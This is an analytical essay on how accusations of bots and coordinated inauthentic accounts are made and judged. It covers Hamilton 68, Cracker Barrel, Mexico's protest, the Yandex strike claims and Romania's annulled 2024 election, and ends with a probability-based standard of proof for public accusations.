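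The Alliance believed the list was at least 98% accurate, leaving up to 12 accounts that "may not be relevant". An account therefore counted as correct if it was relevant to the network. A retired American who sincerely agrees with RT and reposts it every day is relevant, so the figure could be right even if most of the accounts belonged to such people. The two papers that the document cites as tests of the scoring method concern violent extremists and supporters of ISIS rather than accounts like those on the list.

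The 98% figure also relied on a manual review of the final list. But in its 2023 reply, the Alliance for Securing Democracy wrote that the team "did not individually review or verify all accounts", because it was studying the network as a whole. Both statements could be true if the review was quick or partial, but such a review would be weak evidence for a figure as high as 98%.

### Twitter's review and the Alliance's reply

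Twitter could reconstruct the list because the dashboard collected its data through Twitter's API. Roth analysed the accounts in 2017. *Twitter Files* (Soave, 2023) reports that Roth concluded the dashboard wrongly treated many "legitimate right-leaning accounts" as Russian bots. He wanted Twitter to say so publicly, but colleagues dissuaded him. One communications official warned that the company had to be careful about how much it pushed back.

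In *Responding to Hamilton 68*, his Racket News reply to the Alliance, Taibbi says he also interviewed people on the list. He names some people on the list, including Joe Lauria and Dennis Michael Lynch, and says hundreds of the accounts belonged to non-Russians. The interviews are good evidence that the list included real people, but they can't show what share of it was genuine, because Taibbi chose whom to interview. He also published a selection of Twitter's emails, not the whole analysis.

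The Alliance denied that it had selected accounts for being Russian bots. It pointed to guidance it had issued while the dashboard was running, which said that the accounts included bots, trolls and real users, and that many were not in Russia. It also said that some of the people Taibbi named had contributed to RT or worked for outlets that Russian state media often reposted. Those ties explain why the method picked them, but they aren't evidence that these people took part in an influence operation.

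The method, the way the Alliance described it and the way journalists used it deserve separate verdicts.

The method was a reasonable way to follow what people close to Russian media were discussing, but a poor way to find out what Russia was promoting. The Alliance warned in its document that the results would include popular hashtags and random chatter, and said it couldn't tell how much of the content fell into each category. The dashboard also didn't compare its results with the rest of Twitter. If a mass shooting dominated Twitter on a given day, it would probably dominate the dashboard too, whether or not Russia had any interest in it.

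The details in the dashboard's description were careful, and anyone who read the whole document would have learned that the list included genuine users. But the opening summary was misleading. It said that the dashboard "tracks Russian influence operations on Twitter" and that all 600 accounts had a clear connection to Russian influence.

Journalists then went further than the Alliance had. Soave cites a Politico headline that began "The Russian Bots Are Coming", which the documentation didn't support. He also cites a Washington Post headline about "Russia-linked accounts" defending the Fox News host Laura Ingraham. The Post is less clearly at fault, because "linked" was the Alliance's own word. The Alliance says it disputed reports that the Ingraham campaign had Russian origins. Soave, who is hostile to the dashboard, makes the same mistake as the headlines he criticises when he describes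 it as monitoring 600 accounts "alleged to be Russian bots".

The Alliance's reply is weaker where it defends the dashboard's findings. To rebut the charge that it had portrayed conservative conversations as Russian, the Alliance says that the top hashtags were nearly always about Ukraine, Russia and Syria, and that the accounts linked to RT more than to any other site. But the chart of links covers only tweets that mentioned Syria or Ukraine, so it doesn't show what the accounts posted about American politics.

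It also defends its reporting on #releasethememo, a campaign in January 2018 to publish a Republican memo about FBI surveillance. Accounts that Twitter later tied to foreign operations mentioned the hashtag more than 5,000 times. This shows some foreign activity, but the mentions came from Twitter's list of accounts, not Hamilton 68's, so they don't confirm that the dashboard had the right accounts. The Alliance had judged at the time that Russian-linked accounts were probably a "very, very small percentage" of those using the hashtag.

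The secrecy made all of this harder to resolve. The Alliance said it withheld the names because it was unwilling to attribute even one account wrongly in public, and because the users would have changed their behaviour. The first is a good reason not to publish a list. But keeping the list secret also meant that the people on it couldn't object, and that for five years Twitter was the only outsider able to check it, and Twitter didn't publish its conclusions. Letting an independent researcher inspect the list confidentially would have protected the users just as well.

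### Two British "bots" who turned out to be people

In April 2018, a few weeks after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, British officials gave *The Guardian* an analysis of Russian propaganda. It reported that propaganda from Russia-based accounts, many of them automated, had risen by up to 4,000% since the poisoning. The newspaper named two accounts as examples of bots. One, @Ian56789, had posted about 100 times a day for 12 days, mostly to argue that a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma was staged. The other, @Partisangirl, had posted 2,300 times in the same 12 days.

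Ian56789 was a British man named Ian Shilling, who gave Sky News a live interview the next day. Partisangirl was Maram Susli, a Syrian-Australian commentator who had appeared in videos under her own name for years. A search for the account name would have found her.

A committed person can keep up these posting rates if most of the posts are reposts and short replies, though the rates may have looked inhuman to whoever wrote the analysis. For someone awake 16 hours a day, 100 posts a day is about one every ten minutes, and 2,300 posts in 12 days is about one every five minutes.

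The interview refuted the claim that no person was behind Shilling's account. It could not rule out that he used some software to post, and it did not establish whether anyone in Russia had encouraged him. His views resembled the Russian government's, but many people with no connection to it hold similar views.

The 4,000% figure was a separate claim, and two wrong examples don't refute it. But it is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, since a rise from 10 posts to 410 is also a 4,000% increase. If officials chose these two accounts as clear examples, the less clear cases in the analysis were probably no more reliable.

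### How many Cracker Barrel critics were bots?

In August 2025 the American restaurant chain Cracker Barrel introduced a plainer logo, without the drawing of a man leaning on a barrel. Conservatives accused the company of abandoning its traditions, and about a week later it restored the old logo. Two private firms then published estimates of how much of the anger was artificial. PeakMetrics estimated that 44.5% of posts on X early in the dispute were likely from bots, as were 49% of posts calling for a boycott. Cyabra estimated that 21% of the profiles it had examined were fake.

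These figures could both be right, because PeakMetrics counted posts and Cyabra counted profiles. If the fake profiles posted about three times as often as the genuine ones, 21% of the profiles would produce 44.5% of the posts. Both figures could also be wrong. Neither firm provided a list of the accounts or a measured false positive rate with its percentage, so an outsider could run a different detector on posts about Cracker Barrel but couldn't check the firms' own decisions.

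Any estimate of the true share of bot posts depends heavily on the missing error rates. If PeakMetrics' system flags 90% of bot posts and 20% of genuine posts, a result of 44.5% means the true share is 35%. If it instead flags 40% of genuine posts, the true share is only 9%. Many people on X post constantly about politics, and the disputes over Botometer showed how often a detector can mistake such people for bots.

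Many headline writers went further and claimed that bots had manufactured the outrage. Even if PeakMetrics' numbers are accurate, they give this claim little support. More than half of the posts came from accounts it hadn't flagged, and bots made up only a slightly larger share of the boycott posts than of the whole discussion. A reader would also need to know what share of posts the same system flags in an ordinary argument about a brand. If it usually flags 40%, the share in this case was not unusual. Prominent real people had also joined in, including Donald Trump, who urged the company to bring back the old logo.

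Both firms sell services that monitor online conversations, and companies facing public criticism are obvious customers. A large estimate makes the service seem more necessary, and it appeals to companies that would like to believe their critics aren't real. The estimates could still be right, but a firm has less reason to look for its own false positives than a customer has to ask about them.

### Mexico's accusation before a protest

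On 15 November 2025, thousands of people marched in Mexico City against violence and corruption. The call to protest had spread online in the name of Generation Z, and anger had grown after Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan, was murdered two weeks earlier. Two days before the march, officials at President Claudia Sheinbaum's daily press conference presented an analysis of how it was being promoted. They described an expensive digital campaign that used bots and involved opposition politicians, the businessman Ricardo Salinas Pliego and accounts run from abroad.

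The group calling for the march answered that it belonged to no party and spoke for young people tired of violence and abuse of power. Both sides had some evidence. Salinas Pliego and former president Vicente Fox publicly supported the protest, and some young influencers withdrew their backing before it took place. City authorities estimated attendance at about 17,000, and the marchers were of all ages.

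The turnout shows that the protest didn't exist only online. Bots could still have promoted it, because paid accounts can advertise a march that thousands of people sincerely want to join. In its presentation, the government also tended to conflate politicians' open support with covert control.

The new accounts, a prominent part of the evidence, are a weak sign of fakery in this case because people open new accounts to promote any new movement. A fair test would compare them with the accounts that promoted other new movements of a similar size. Supporting the claims about money requires invoices or payment records. To show that the campaign was "behind" the march, the government would have needed evidence about the marchers, such as a survey of how they had heard about it.

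The government was the target of the protest, so it had more to gain from the accusation than a platform or a university would. It made the accusation before anyone could see how many people would come.

### The Yandex chart

The October 2026 story that drone strikes on Yandex's data centres had silenced Russian bots was unusual because nobody had produced a list of accounts. People believed that the bots had just disappeared, and inferred from this that there had been large numbers of them.

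The claim spread fast. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* reports that six of the most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views in total. The posts said that accounts run from Russia had gone quiet in communities around the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), Trump's MAGA movement, the British party Reform UK and critics of the American health official Anthony Fauci. President Volodymyr Zelensky told a conference in Warsaw that it was "a little easier to breathe" on many platforms. Allnutt's *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence* reports that many technology researchers disputed Zelensky's claim.

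The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. Fornusek (2026), in *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops*, reports that automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to 54.7% after a strike in Ryazan region and to 0.3% after one in Vladimir region. The numbers were real, but most of the traffic came from Yandex's search crawlers, programs that visit web pages to index them, which stopped when the data centres lost power.

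Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, points out that the chart covers only "verified bots", automated visitors whose operators Cloudflare has identified. Someone running fake voters on X would be unlikely to register them with Cloudflare. The chart also counts visits to websites that use Cloudflare's services, not posts on social media.

Some news sites missed the distinction. InternetUA's *Після ударів по дата-центрах Яндекса різко впав бот-трафік* (2026) reported that the drop in traffic had sharply reduced the activity of disinformation bots, citing Cloudflare's charts. One widely viewed post put the Reform UK logo next to the chart, which contains no data about Reform UK.

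Other graphs appeared to show a drop in posts on X containing phrases such as "Free Palestine", but researchers found that some of them included an unfinished day, according to i24NEWS's *Ukraine hits Yandex data centers; Zelensky claims fewer bots, hate speech online* (2026). If people post at a steady rate, a graph made at noon will show about half as many posts for that day as for the day before.

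The most popular claim about the AfD came from Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament. He shared a chart showing activity around the party falling by 30% and then 56%, and said it was telling if confirmed. The chart named neither a platform nor a source. The next day *Le Parisien* repeated the claim under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity. Jarosław Wolski, a Polish political scientist, had shared a graphic with the same 56% figure. Facciani (2026), in *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*, reports that Wolski later deleted it and apologised, explaining that the original had turned out to be AI-generated.

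### What happened to the posts

Graphika, a firm that maps online communities, compared Sunday 11 October with the Sunday before. Posts from accounts in its AfD-related communities fell 4%, from 42,040 to 40,365, and the number of accounts posting fell from 1,037 to 1,022. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday post total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. A 56% fall would have left about 18,500 posts. Graphika also found that none of the communities in the viral posts had lost their active accounts or their heaviest posters.

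This is strong evidence against a collapse but much weaker evidence against a small change. Because the weekly total can move by 38%, a network that wrote 5% or 10% of the posts could disappear without a noticeable change in the total. The steady number of accounts makes this less likely, since other accounts would have had to replace the missing ones on the same day. If Graphika's maps leave out small accounts that only reply to other people, the data could also miss a drop in hostile replies, which many users thought had disappeared.

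Outsiders also can't repeat the AfD count, because Graphika's data is proprietary and the firm decides which accounts belong to a community. Graphika's conclusion is more believable because other people reached it with different data. Facciani reports that Kate Starbird of the University of Washington found no collapse in conversation about the AfD, and that Clemson researchers who follow political bot networks found no real decline. He says his own searches for polarising keywords on X and Meta's platforms turned up nothing either.

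In Poland, two parts of the state contradicted each other. Tomasz Siemoniak, the minister who coordinates the special services, said the internal security service had told him of a "radical decline in Russian bot activity online". The government published no data to support this. NASK, a state research institute, had monitored disinformation accounts from 30 September to 11 October and recorded no significant decrease. Only NASK described what it had measured, though the security service may have had better sources.

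LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, found that Russia-linked networks had kept their usual weekly rhythm (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had earlier spread fake copies of the German newspaper *Die Welt* was now promoting a fake version of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. LetsData analyst Roman Osadchuk saw a moderate dip in activity over the weekend among both real users and bots. He told Fornusek that he thought the dip was a coincidence, though technical trouble at the companies running the operations could also explain it.

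### Evidence that something did fall

The best evidence that strikes on Yandex data centres affected suspected fake accounts comes from Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation, a government body. It studied Facebook and Telegram accounts that showed signs of inauthentic behaviour, across 26 topics in Ukrainian online discussion. *На що вплинули удари по дата-центрах російського Яндексу*, an article on the Ukrainian site Texty, reports that these accounts' messages fell by 83.6% on 8 October, after one data centre had stopped completely, and by 42.6% on 12 October, after another had. The number of active accounts also fell. There was no similar fall after a strike on 9 October that only damaged a data centre.

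An 83.6% drop is large, and the timing fits. But the study covered only 6 to 12 October, which is too short to show how much these accounts' activity varies in a normal week. It would also help to compare them with ordinary accounts discussing the same topics on the same days. If those accounts also went quiet, a change in the news or an internet outage would be a better explanation than a bot software failure.

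The recovery also contradicts the viral story. On 10 and 11 October, the suspect accounts were posting more than they had on 7 October, before the first shutdown. But the traffic in Cloudflare's chart fell almost to zero on 11 October, so the accounts did not depend on that traffic.

A month later, Vivdych (2026), in *Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?*, described a study by the Ukrainian group CAT-UA, which found that pro-Kremlin messaging fell on both 8 and 11 October for three of the five topics it tracked. The headline's phrase, "indirect signs of a partial dip", seems about right. If each topic were equally likely to rise or fall on each day, independently, at least three of the five would fall on both days about one time in ten.

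Graphika's clearest declines were also in Russian-speaking spaces. Facciani suggests that internet outages inside Russia may have caused some of the drop on Telegram. A brief local disruption is therefore plausible, but there is almost no evidence for the claim about Western politics. Russian operations often use servers outside Russia to hide their origin, which is another reason to doubt that damage to Yandex would stop accounts posing as Germans or Americans.

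Many people sincerely thought that social media had become nicer. Facciani passes on the writer Mike Sowden's explanation that people posted cheerful messages about the missing bots, others responded, and the platforms' algorithms then showed them more cheerful messages. Threads had also changed its algorithm at about the same time. If he is right, the feeds did improve for a while, but for reasons unrelated to Yandex. The technology writer Nick Heer argues in *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) that blaming foreign propaganda for hostility online makes it harder to confront the platforms and the local users who cause much of it.

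### Why these cases can't give an error rate

In each of these cases, the people who measured something, or their audience, drew a broader conclusion than the measurement supported. Hamilton 68's analysts measured who interacted with pro-Russian accounts, and readers concluded that the accounts were Russian bots. British officials had counted posts, and Cloudflare had counted crawlers. The Mexican government described online promotion of a march and presented it as an explanation for the march. In the Cracker Barrel case, there is the further problem that nobody outside the firms can tell whether the measurement itself was sound.

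The corrections mostly came from people with evidence that the accusers lacked or hadn't looked for, such as Twitter's records, a live television interview or months of earlier post counts. None of the corrections ruled out bots. Russia ran fake accounts in 2018 and still does in 2026, and some of the accounts that attacked Cracker Barrel were probably automated.

These cases don't show that most accusations of this kind are false. They are well known because people disputed them, and correct accusations usually go undisputed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accusations are false, and critics publicly challenge 30 of the false ones and 10 of the true ones. Then 75% of the disputed accusations would be false, compared with 5% of all accusations.

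The selection can also hide errors, because false accusations rarely become disputed cases when the accused don't know about them. Ian Shilling could go on television because a newspaper had printed his account name, but the people on Hamilton 68's list didn't know they were on it, and a user whom a firm has counted as part of a percentage will never find out. X named none of the 200,000 accounts in its August 2026 disclosure, so if some of them belonged to genuine users, those people would have had difficulty connecting their suspension to the announcement.

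To estimate how often accusations are wrong, someone would have to list all the accusations made over a period, draw a random sample and check each accusation in it equally thoroughly, including those nobody had questioned. For most of them, the checker would need account lists. Checking claims about who ran the accounts would also require the platforms' internal records.

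## Can such evidence justify annulling an election?

In Romania, claims about coordinated accounts helped overturn a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few had expected to do well, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. Twelve days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Its evidence of illegal campaigning was much better than its evidence about suspicious accounts.

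### From the first round to the annulment

Georgescu declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign, which he ran mostly on TikTok. No candidate won a majority, so he was due to face Elena Lasconi in a run-off on 8 December. Two other candidates asked the court to annul the first round. The court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December.

On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes that the intelligence services and the Interior Ministry had prepared for the Supreme Council of National Defence. The Constitutional Court then re-examined the election on its own initiative and unanimously annulled it on 6 December, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025). By then, some people had already voted in the run-off.

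*The digital Trojan Horse in Romania's elections* (Lolomadze, 2025) reports that on 9 March 2025 the electoral bureau barred Georgescu from the rerun. In April an appeal court in Ploiești ruled against the annulment, but the High Court overturned that decision, according to EDMO (2025), a European network that studies disinformation. Nicușor Dan won the presidency in May.

### What the notes claimed about the accounts

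The Romanian Intelligence Service made the main claim about coordination in its *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). It described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. It said that 797 of them were created in 2016 and had done very little until 11 November. The service didn't name the accounts or explain how it had decided that they formed a network.

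The service found no shared IP addresses and treated this as a deliberate technique. But unrelated people also have different IP addresses. If both shared and separate addresses are taken as signs of coordination, IP records can never count against the claim.

The creation dates caused another dispute. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) objected that the 797 accounts were older than TikTok itself. Lupășteanu's *PresidentialElections2024/SRI specifications regarding TikTok network* (2024) reported the SRI's explanation that people outside China could have used VPNs to register from 2016. A simpler possibility is that some accounts came from Musical.ly, an older app that TikTok absorbed in 2018. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the account names.

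The evidence of smaller-scale coordination was better. A Telegram channel with 1,088 subscribers on election day told supporters which hashtags and emoji to use, and how to alter videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. TikTok found 1,183 accounts that had put the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos. It thought 76 of them existed only to promote Georgescu, and linked most of the others to real people who had volunteered. A group of 83 accounts had used a particular string of emoji in 2,912 comments, 23% of which came from Georgescu's official account. Even if the two groups didn't overlap, they contained only 1,266 accounts, about 5% of the alleged 25,000.

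### What they claimed about Russia

The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) describes the accounts' activity as "allegedly coordinated by a state actor" but doesn't name the state. According to the note, investigators found no direct link between the accounts, no bot farms on TikTok and no sign of connected devices. TikTok thought the accounts were basically "coordinated volunteers". A foreign state could still have directed the volunteers through Telegram, but the note contains no evidence that one did.

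Russia appears mainly in the Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024). The published extract explains why Russia is hostile to Romania and how it has interfered elsewhere, but doesn't connect Russia to Georgescu or the TikTok accounts. Spotmedia's *Analysis of declassified reports* points out that the full document is much longer, so officials may have seen better evidence than the public did.

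The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* describes a separate campaign that paid more than 100 influencers. They posted videos about the qualities of an ideal president, without naming anyone, and used the hashtag #echilibrusiverticalitate ("balance and verticality"). Other accounts, some apparently fake, then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. Most of the influencers didn't know whom they were promoting. The ministry called the method identical to one Russia had used in Ukraine because both campaigns paid small influencers, gave them scripts and later deleted the evidence, but a commercial advertiser could do all of this too.

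The notes also describe more than 85,000 cyberattacks on election systems. The Romanian Intelligence Service thought the attacker had the resources of a state, but said it had no clear data on the attacker or the effect on the election. The agency responsible for the vote-counting systems found no sign that anyone had compromised voting data, according to Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024).

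### The money and the ruling

The financial evidence was more specific. TikTok confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who used the account name bogpr, had paid $381,000 to users involved in promoting Georgescu between 24 October and 24 November. The Romanian Intelligence Service put his total donations on TikTok at more than €1 million. These figures were hard to reconcile with a campaign that had officially cost nothing, although they did not show that Georgescu had arranged the payments.

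The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024) relies on the declassified notes for its facts. The judges found that Georgescu's promotional material lacked the labels that election law requires, that the misuse of algorithms gave him an unfair advantage, and that the notes contradicted his declaration of zero spending. They didn't name a foreign state, say how many accounts were fake or estimate how many votes the campaign changed.

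The judges wrote that one candidate's extra exposure had reduced the others' exposure "in direct proportion". This is plausible if candidates compete for a fixed amount of attention, but the ruling contains no viewing figures.

*Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025) summarises the ruling as a finding of "vote rigging", which could mislead readers. The court said that the campaign had manipulated voters, but it didn't say that anyone had altered ballots or the count, which it had confirmed four days earlier.

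### What later inquiries changed

After the annulment, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced payment for the influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, a governing party with its own presidential candidate. The agency the party had hired said its brief used a different hashtag and somebody had changed the hashtag. If Snoop's account is right, investigators misidentified the client because the campaign resembled a Russian one. The account doesn't explain who added Georgescu's name in the comments, and a foreign operation could have hijacked a campaign paid for by a Romanian party.

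VIGINUM's *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025), the French agency's report on the election, draws mostly on Romanian documents, TikTok's statements and press investigations. But VIGINUM added technical evidence about FA Agency, a supposedly South African company that offered influencers €1,000 to post a video. It linked FA Agency to a group that markets online casinos and to a Ukrainian advertising agency. These links suggest a commercial network, whose client remains unknown.

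VIGINUM also wrote that heavy exposure online isn't enough to explain a vote, and that the Romanian authorities had only suggested that a foreign actor was involved. Yet *France’s cyber agency warns TikTok manipulation could again hit Romania’s vote* credits VIGINUM with uncovering a large Russian influence operation.

TikTok's removals confirm that covert networks targeted Romania. InfoRadar (2025), a Romanian Defence Ministry site, reports that TikTok removed six networks between September and December 2024, and that their accounts supported several candidates, especially Georgescu. But according to VIGINUM, TikTok said the largest network, with 27,199 accounts, mainly promoted the nationalist party AUR, whose leader was running against Georgescu, and promoted Georgescu "to a lesser extent". That network was close in size to the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence note, but this doesn't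 show that they were the same accounts.

Fake accounts that support a candidate may not come from the candidate's side. During the 2025 rerun, Victor Ponta's campaign complained of a bot attack after videos with a few thousand views received nearly 90,000 likes. EDMO reports that TikTok removed more than 16,000 fake accounts following him. A rival could buy such accounts to make a candidate look dishonest, so a court would need evidence of who paid for them.

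Prosecutors focused on money. In March 2025 police arrested Peșchir, and prosecutors accused him of 265 counts of voter bribery involving $879,000, according to the investigative outlet VSquare. A conviction would establish that he made illegal payments, but not how many votes they bought or whether Russia was involved. The charges prosecutors had brought against Georgescu that February included making false statements about the sources of his campaign funding. That charge is directly relevant to his declaration that he spent nothing, but not to who ran the TikTok accounts. In September 2025 prosecutors also indicted him over an alleged plot to cause unrest after the annulment, which can't support the court's earlier findings about the election.

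Better evidence about Russia may exist in secret. Ernst's *Romania reportedly holds hard evidence of Russian interference in 2024 presidential elections* describes a May 2025 report by the French outlet Mediapart, in which unnamed French officials said Romania had traced the cyberattacks to Russia's foreign intelligence service. This would be important if true, but readers can't check it, and tracing the cyberattacks wouldn't by itself show who ran the TikTok accounts.

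BROD's *Undermining democracy* (2024) notes that the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its handling of election risks. The proceedings concern TikTok's duties under the Digital Services Act, which it could have breached whether the accounts belonged to Russian agents or Romanian volunteers.

### Which findings could outsiders check?

The first four findings below concern campaign rules, and the last three concern coordinated accounts:

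| Finding | Public evidence | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Georgescu declared no spending | His official declaration | What he declared, but not what he knew about other people's payments |
| Election videos lacked the required labels | The videos | Any copies that people had saved |
| Influencers hid that someone had paid them | Their posts and later admissions | The missing labels and some of the payments |
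| Peșchir paid accounts that promoted Georgescu | A total that TikTok gave the authorities | Individual payments, if recipients shared their records |
| Supporters coordinated through Telegram | The channel's instructions | Whether TikTok posts followed the instructions |
| 25,000 accounts formed one network | A total and some activity dates | Almost nothing without the account names |
| A state directed the accounts | A reference to an unnamed "state actor" | Nothing |

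Someone could break the campaign rules without using fake accounts, and a foreign state could run thousands of fake accounts for a candidate who knew nothing about them. The court's findings about labels and spending therefore don't depend on the 25,000 accounts. Its finding about unequal visibility partly does, because the judges attributed the extra visibility to both manipulation and missing labels.

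### The Venice Commission's test

Seven weeks after the Romanian annulment, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, published general guidance in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). The report says that a court should annul an election only as a last resort, and only if clearly established facts prove irregularities serious enough that they may have influenced the outcome. It does not assess the facts of the Romanian case.

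The Commission thinks that requiring proof of an actual effect on the result would set the standard too high. It would instead require "genuine and objective doubts" about the result. A court that acts on its own initiative must explain what evidence it used and why it believes the irregularities may have mattered. National rules can be stricter, and the Commission lists Romania among the countries that appear to require that an effect be more likely than not.

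Judges must take particular care with online campaigning, because popularity on social media isn't a violation and supporters may act independently of a candidate. They have to identify which rule somebody broke. The Commission adds that a decision must specify the violations and the evidence, and must not rest "solely on classified intelligence", which can only provide context.

The notes were public by the time the Romanian court ruled, but declassifying an agency's conclusions doesn't reveal the evidence behind them. Voters could read that 25,000 accounts formed a network but couldn't check whether this was true. The Commission's stated reason for the rule is that decisions should be transparent and verifiable, and publishing the notes only partly achieved this.

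The Commission also says that candidates who lose a mandate through annulment should be able to submit evidence and arguments. Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that he had no chance to refute the accusations. In February 2025 the court ruled his application inadmissible, mainly because the rights he invoked didn't cover a dispute over this kind of presidential election. It didn't decide whether the evidence was sound or whether the Romanian procedure had been fair.

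### Could the campaign have changed the result?

The Romanian Intelligence Service claimed that the TikTok campaign had secured Georgescu's first-round victory. Its evidence was the timing of his rise, from below 1% in polls in early November to 10.6% on 20–21 November and then 22.94% of the vote. A successful campaign would produce this pattern, but so would voters deciding late or polls underestimating him. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs also reported finding no artificial amplification on TikTok up to 24 November, and said that views reached the hundreds of millions only after 25 November, which was too late to affect the first round.

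Irregularities at polling stations are often easier to assess than online influence operations. If officials lose 500 ballots and the margin is 5,000, the lost ballots can't have changed the winner. Views of a TikTok video can't be compared with the margin in this way, because the same person may watch ten videos without changing their mind.

Surveys wouldn't easily settle the matter. Suppose 40% of people who saw Georgescu's videos voted for him, compared with 15% of those who didn't. TikTok shows people more of what they already like, so his supporters would have seen more of the videos even if the videos persuaded nobody. If TikTok had shown the videos to a random group of users, researchers could compare that group's votes with everyone else's. But this would measure the effect of all the videos, including legal ones, while the court needed to know what would have happened with proper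 labels, declared spending and no fake accounts.

The closeness of the race gives the court some support, although the ruling doesn't mention it. Georgescu received about 2.12 million votes and Lasconi about 1.77 million. The prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu, finished third and missed the run-off by 2,740 votes. About one in six of Georgescu's voters would have had to stay at home for him to finish third. But if the campaign took slightly more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it could have changed who faced Georgescu.

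That makes it quite plausible that the irregularities affected who reached the run-off. But 2,740 votes were only about 0.03% of the total, so almost any campaign violation could have made the difference. If that possibility were enough, every close election would be open to annulment. This is why the Venice Commission also requires the irregularities to be serious and clearly established.

### Was the annulment justified?

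The court's defenders can point to a real emergency. The run-off was two days away, and removing a president after the inauguration would have been far more disruptive than stopping the election. TikTok had confirmed large payments that Georgescu's declaration didn't include. The electoral bureau had ordered the removal of unlabelled material, but the Romanian Intelligence Service reported that much of it was still visible on election day. Other candidates' videos carried political labels and, according to the service, TikTok restricted them much more. The court's president argues in Lawyers Week's *Marian Enache, President of the Constitutional Court of Romania* that Romanian law allowed the court to act on its own initiative in exceptional circumstances.

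Critics can accept all of this and still object to the ruling. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) calls the decision "extreme and deeply concerning" in a democracy and notes that the court had refused to annul the first round four days earlier. In *Venice Commission*, the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH concludes from the guidance that the annulment violated several democratic standards. The judges discarded more than nine million votes without hearing Georgescu's evidence or showing how the violations might have changed the result. They also didn't explain why they couldn't postpone the run-off for a short hearing.

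The court didn't have time to complete a full investigation, but it could still have written more about the effect on the vote. For example, it could have discussed the narrow margin for second place or compared how many people saw labelled and unlabelled videos. It could also have asked an independent expert to inspect a sample of the 25,000 accounts confidentially, although that might have taken longer than two days.

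The evidence of undeclared money and unlabelled advertising justified an urgent investigation and, if confirmed, penalties. It might also have justified annulment if the court had heard the candidates and explained why violations on this scale could have changed who reached the run-off. The published evidence about coordinated accounts was much too weak by itself to justify annulment. The ruling therefore falls short of the standard the Venice Commission later set out, although a better-documented case might have led to the same decision.

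## What standard of proof should a public accusation meet?

How much evidence an accuser needs depends on what happens if the accusation is wrong. Romania's declassified notes were too weak to justify annulling an election, but they would have been enough to justify asking TikTok for its records on the 25,000 accounts.

### What an error costs

A firm that overestimates the share of bots in a discussion misleads its readers but doesn't accuse anyone in particular. A false "suspected bot" label makes strangers distrust an account until the platform removes the label. Suspending an account cuts its owner off from friends or customers, though a successful appeal can restore it. A public accusation that names someone is harder to undo because copies stay online after a correction. Government sanctions can freeze a company's assets, and a court finding can end a candidacy or discard nine million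 votes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains how to turn such costs into a threshold for criminal trials, and the same reasoning works here. Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is true. Accusing someone does less expected harm than staying silent if

*p* / (1 − *p*) > cost of a false accusation / cost of a missed one

If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 90%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they arguably are in a civil case, the threshold is 50%.

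The harm from missing an operation varies too. A network that gives people the wrong polling date on the eve of an election is more urgent than one that praises a cryptocurrency. Urgency could justify a lower standard of proof, but the argument is easy to abuse, since a government facing a protest will usually think the danger is great. A platform that needs to act quickly can limit the posts' reach for a day while it investigates, without lowering its standard for naming anyone.

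### How much a flag proves

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the accusation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the accusation is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test of Botometer implies a likelihood ratio of about 8 for scores above 0.76, meaning that a bot is about eight times as likely as a human-run account to score that high. If 5% of accounts are bots, a flagged account therefore has only about a 30% chance of being one. To be 95% certain, the accuser would need a likelihood ratio of 361 (19 × 19) to raise the odds from 1:19 to 19:1.

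Calling the flag worthless because most flagged accounts belong to people would also be a mistake, which lawyers call the defence attorney's fallacy. Raising the probability from 5% to 30% is a good reason to look at an account more closely, but not to accuse its owner.

A likelihood ratio compares two specific explanations. Suppose an account posts mostly during office hours in Beijing. That is much more likely if the Chinese government runs the account than if an American enthusiast does, but it is about equally likely if a Chinese marketing company runs it for a private client. The posting times are therefore strong evidence against the enthusiast, but they do little to show whether the government or a marketing company runs the account.

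The table applies the threshold formula to four steps an accuser might take. The cost ratios are illustrative value judgements, and the last column again assumes that 5% of accounts are bots.

| Step | How much worse a false accusation is than a missed one | Minimum probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Label on an account | 3 times | 75% | 57 |
| Suspension with a quick appeal | 9 times | 90% | 171 |
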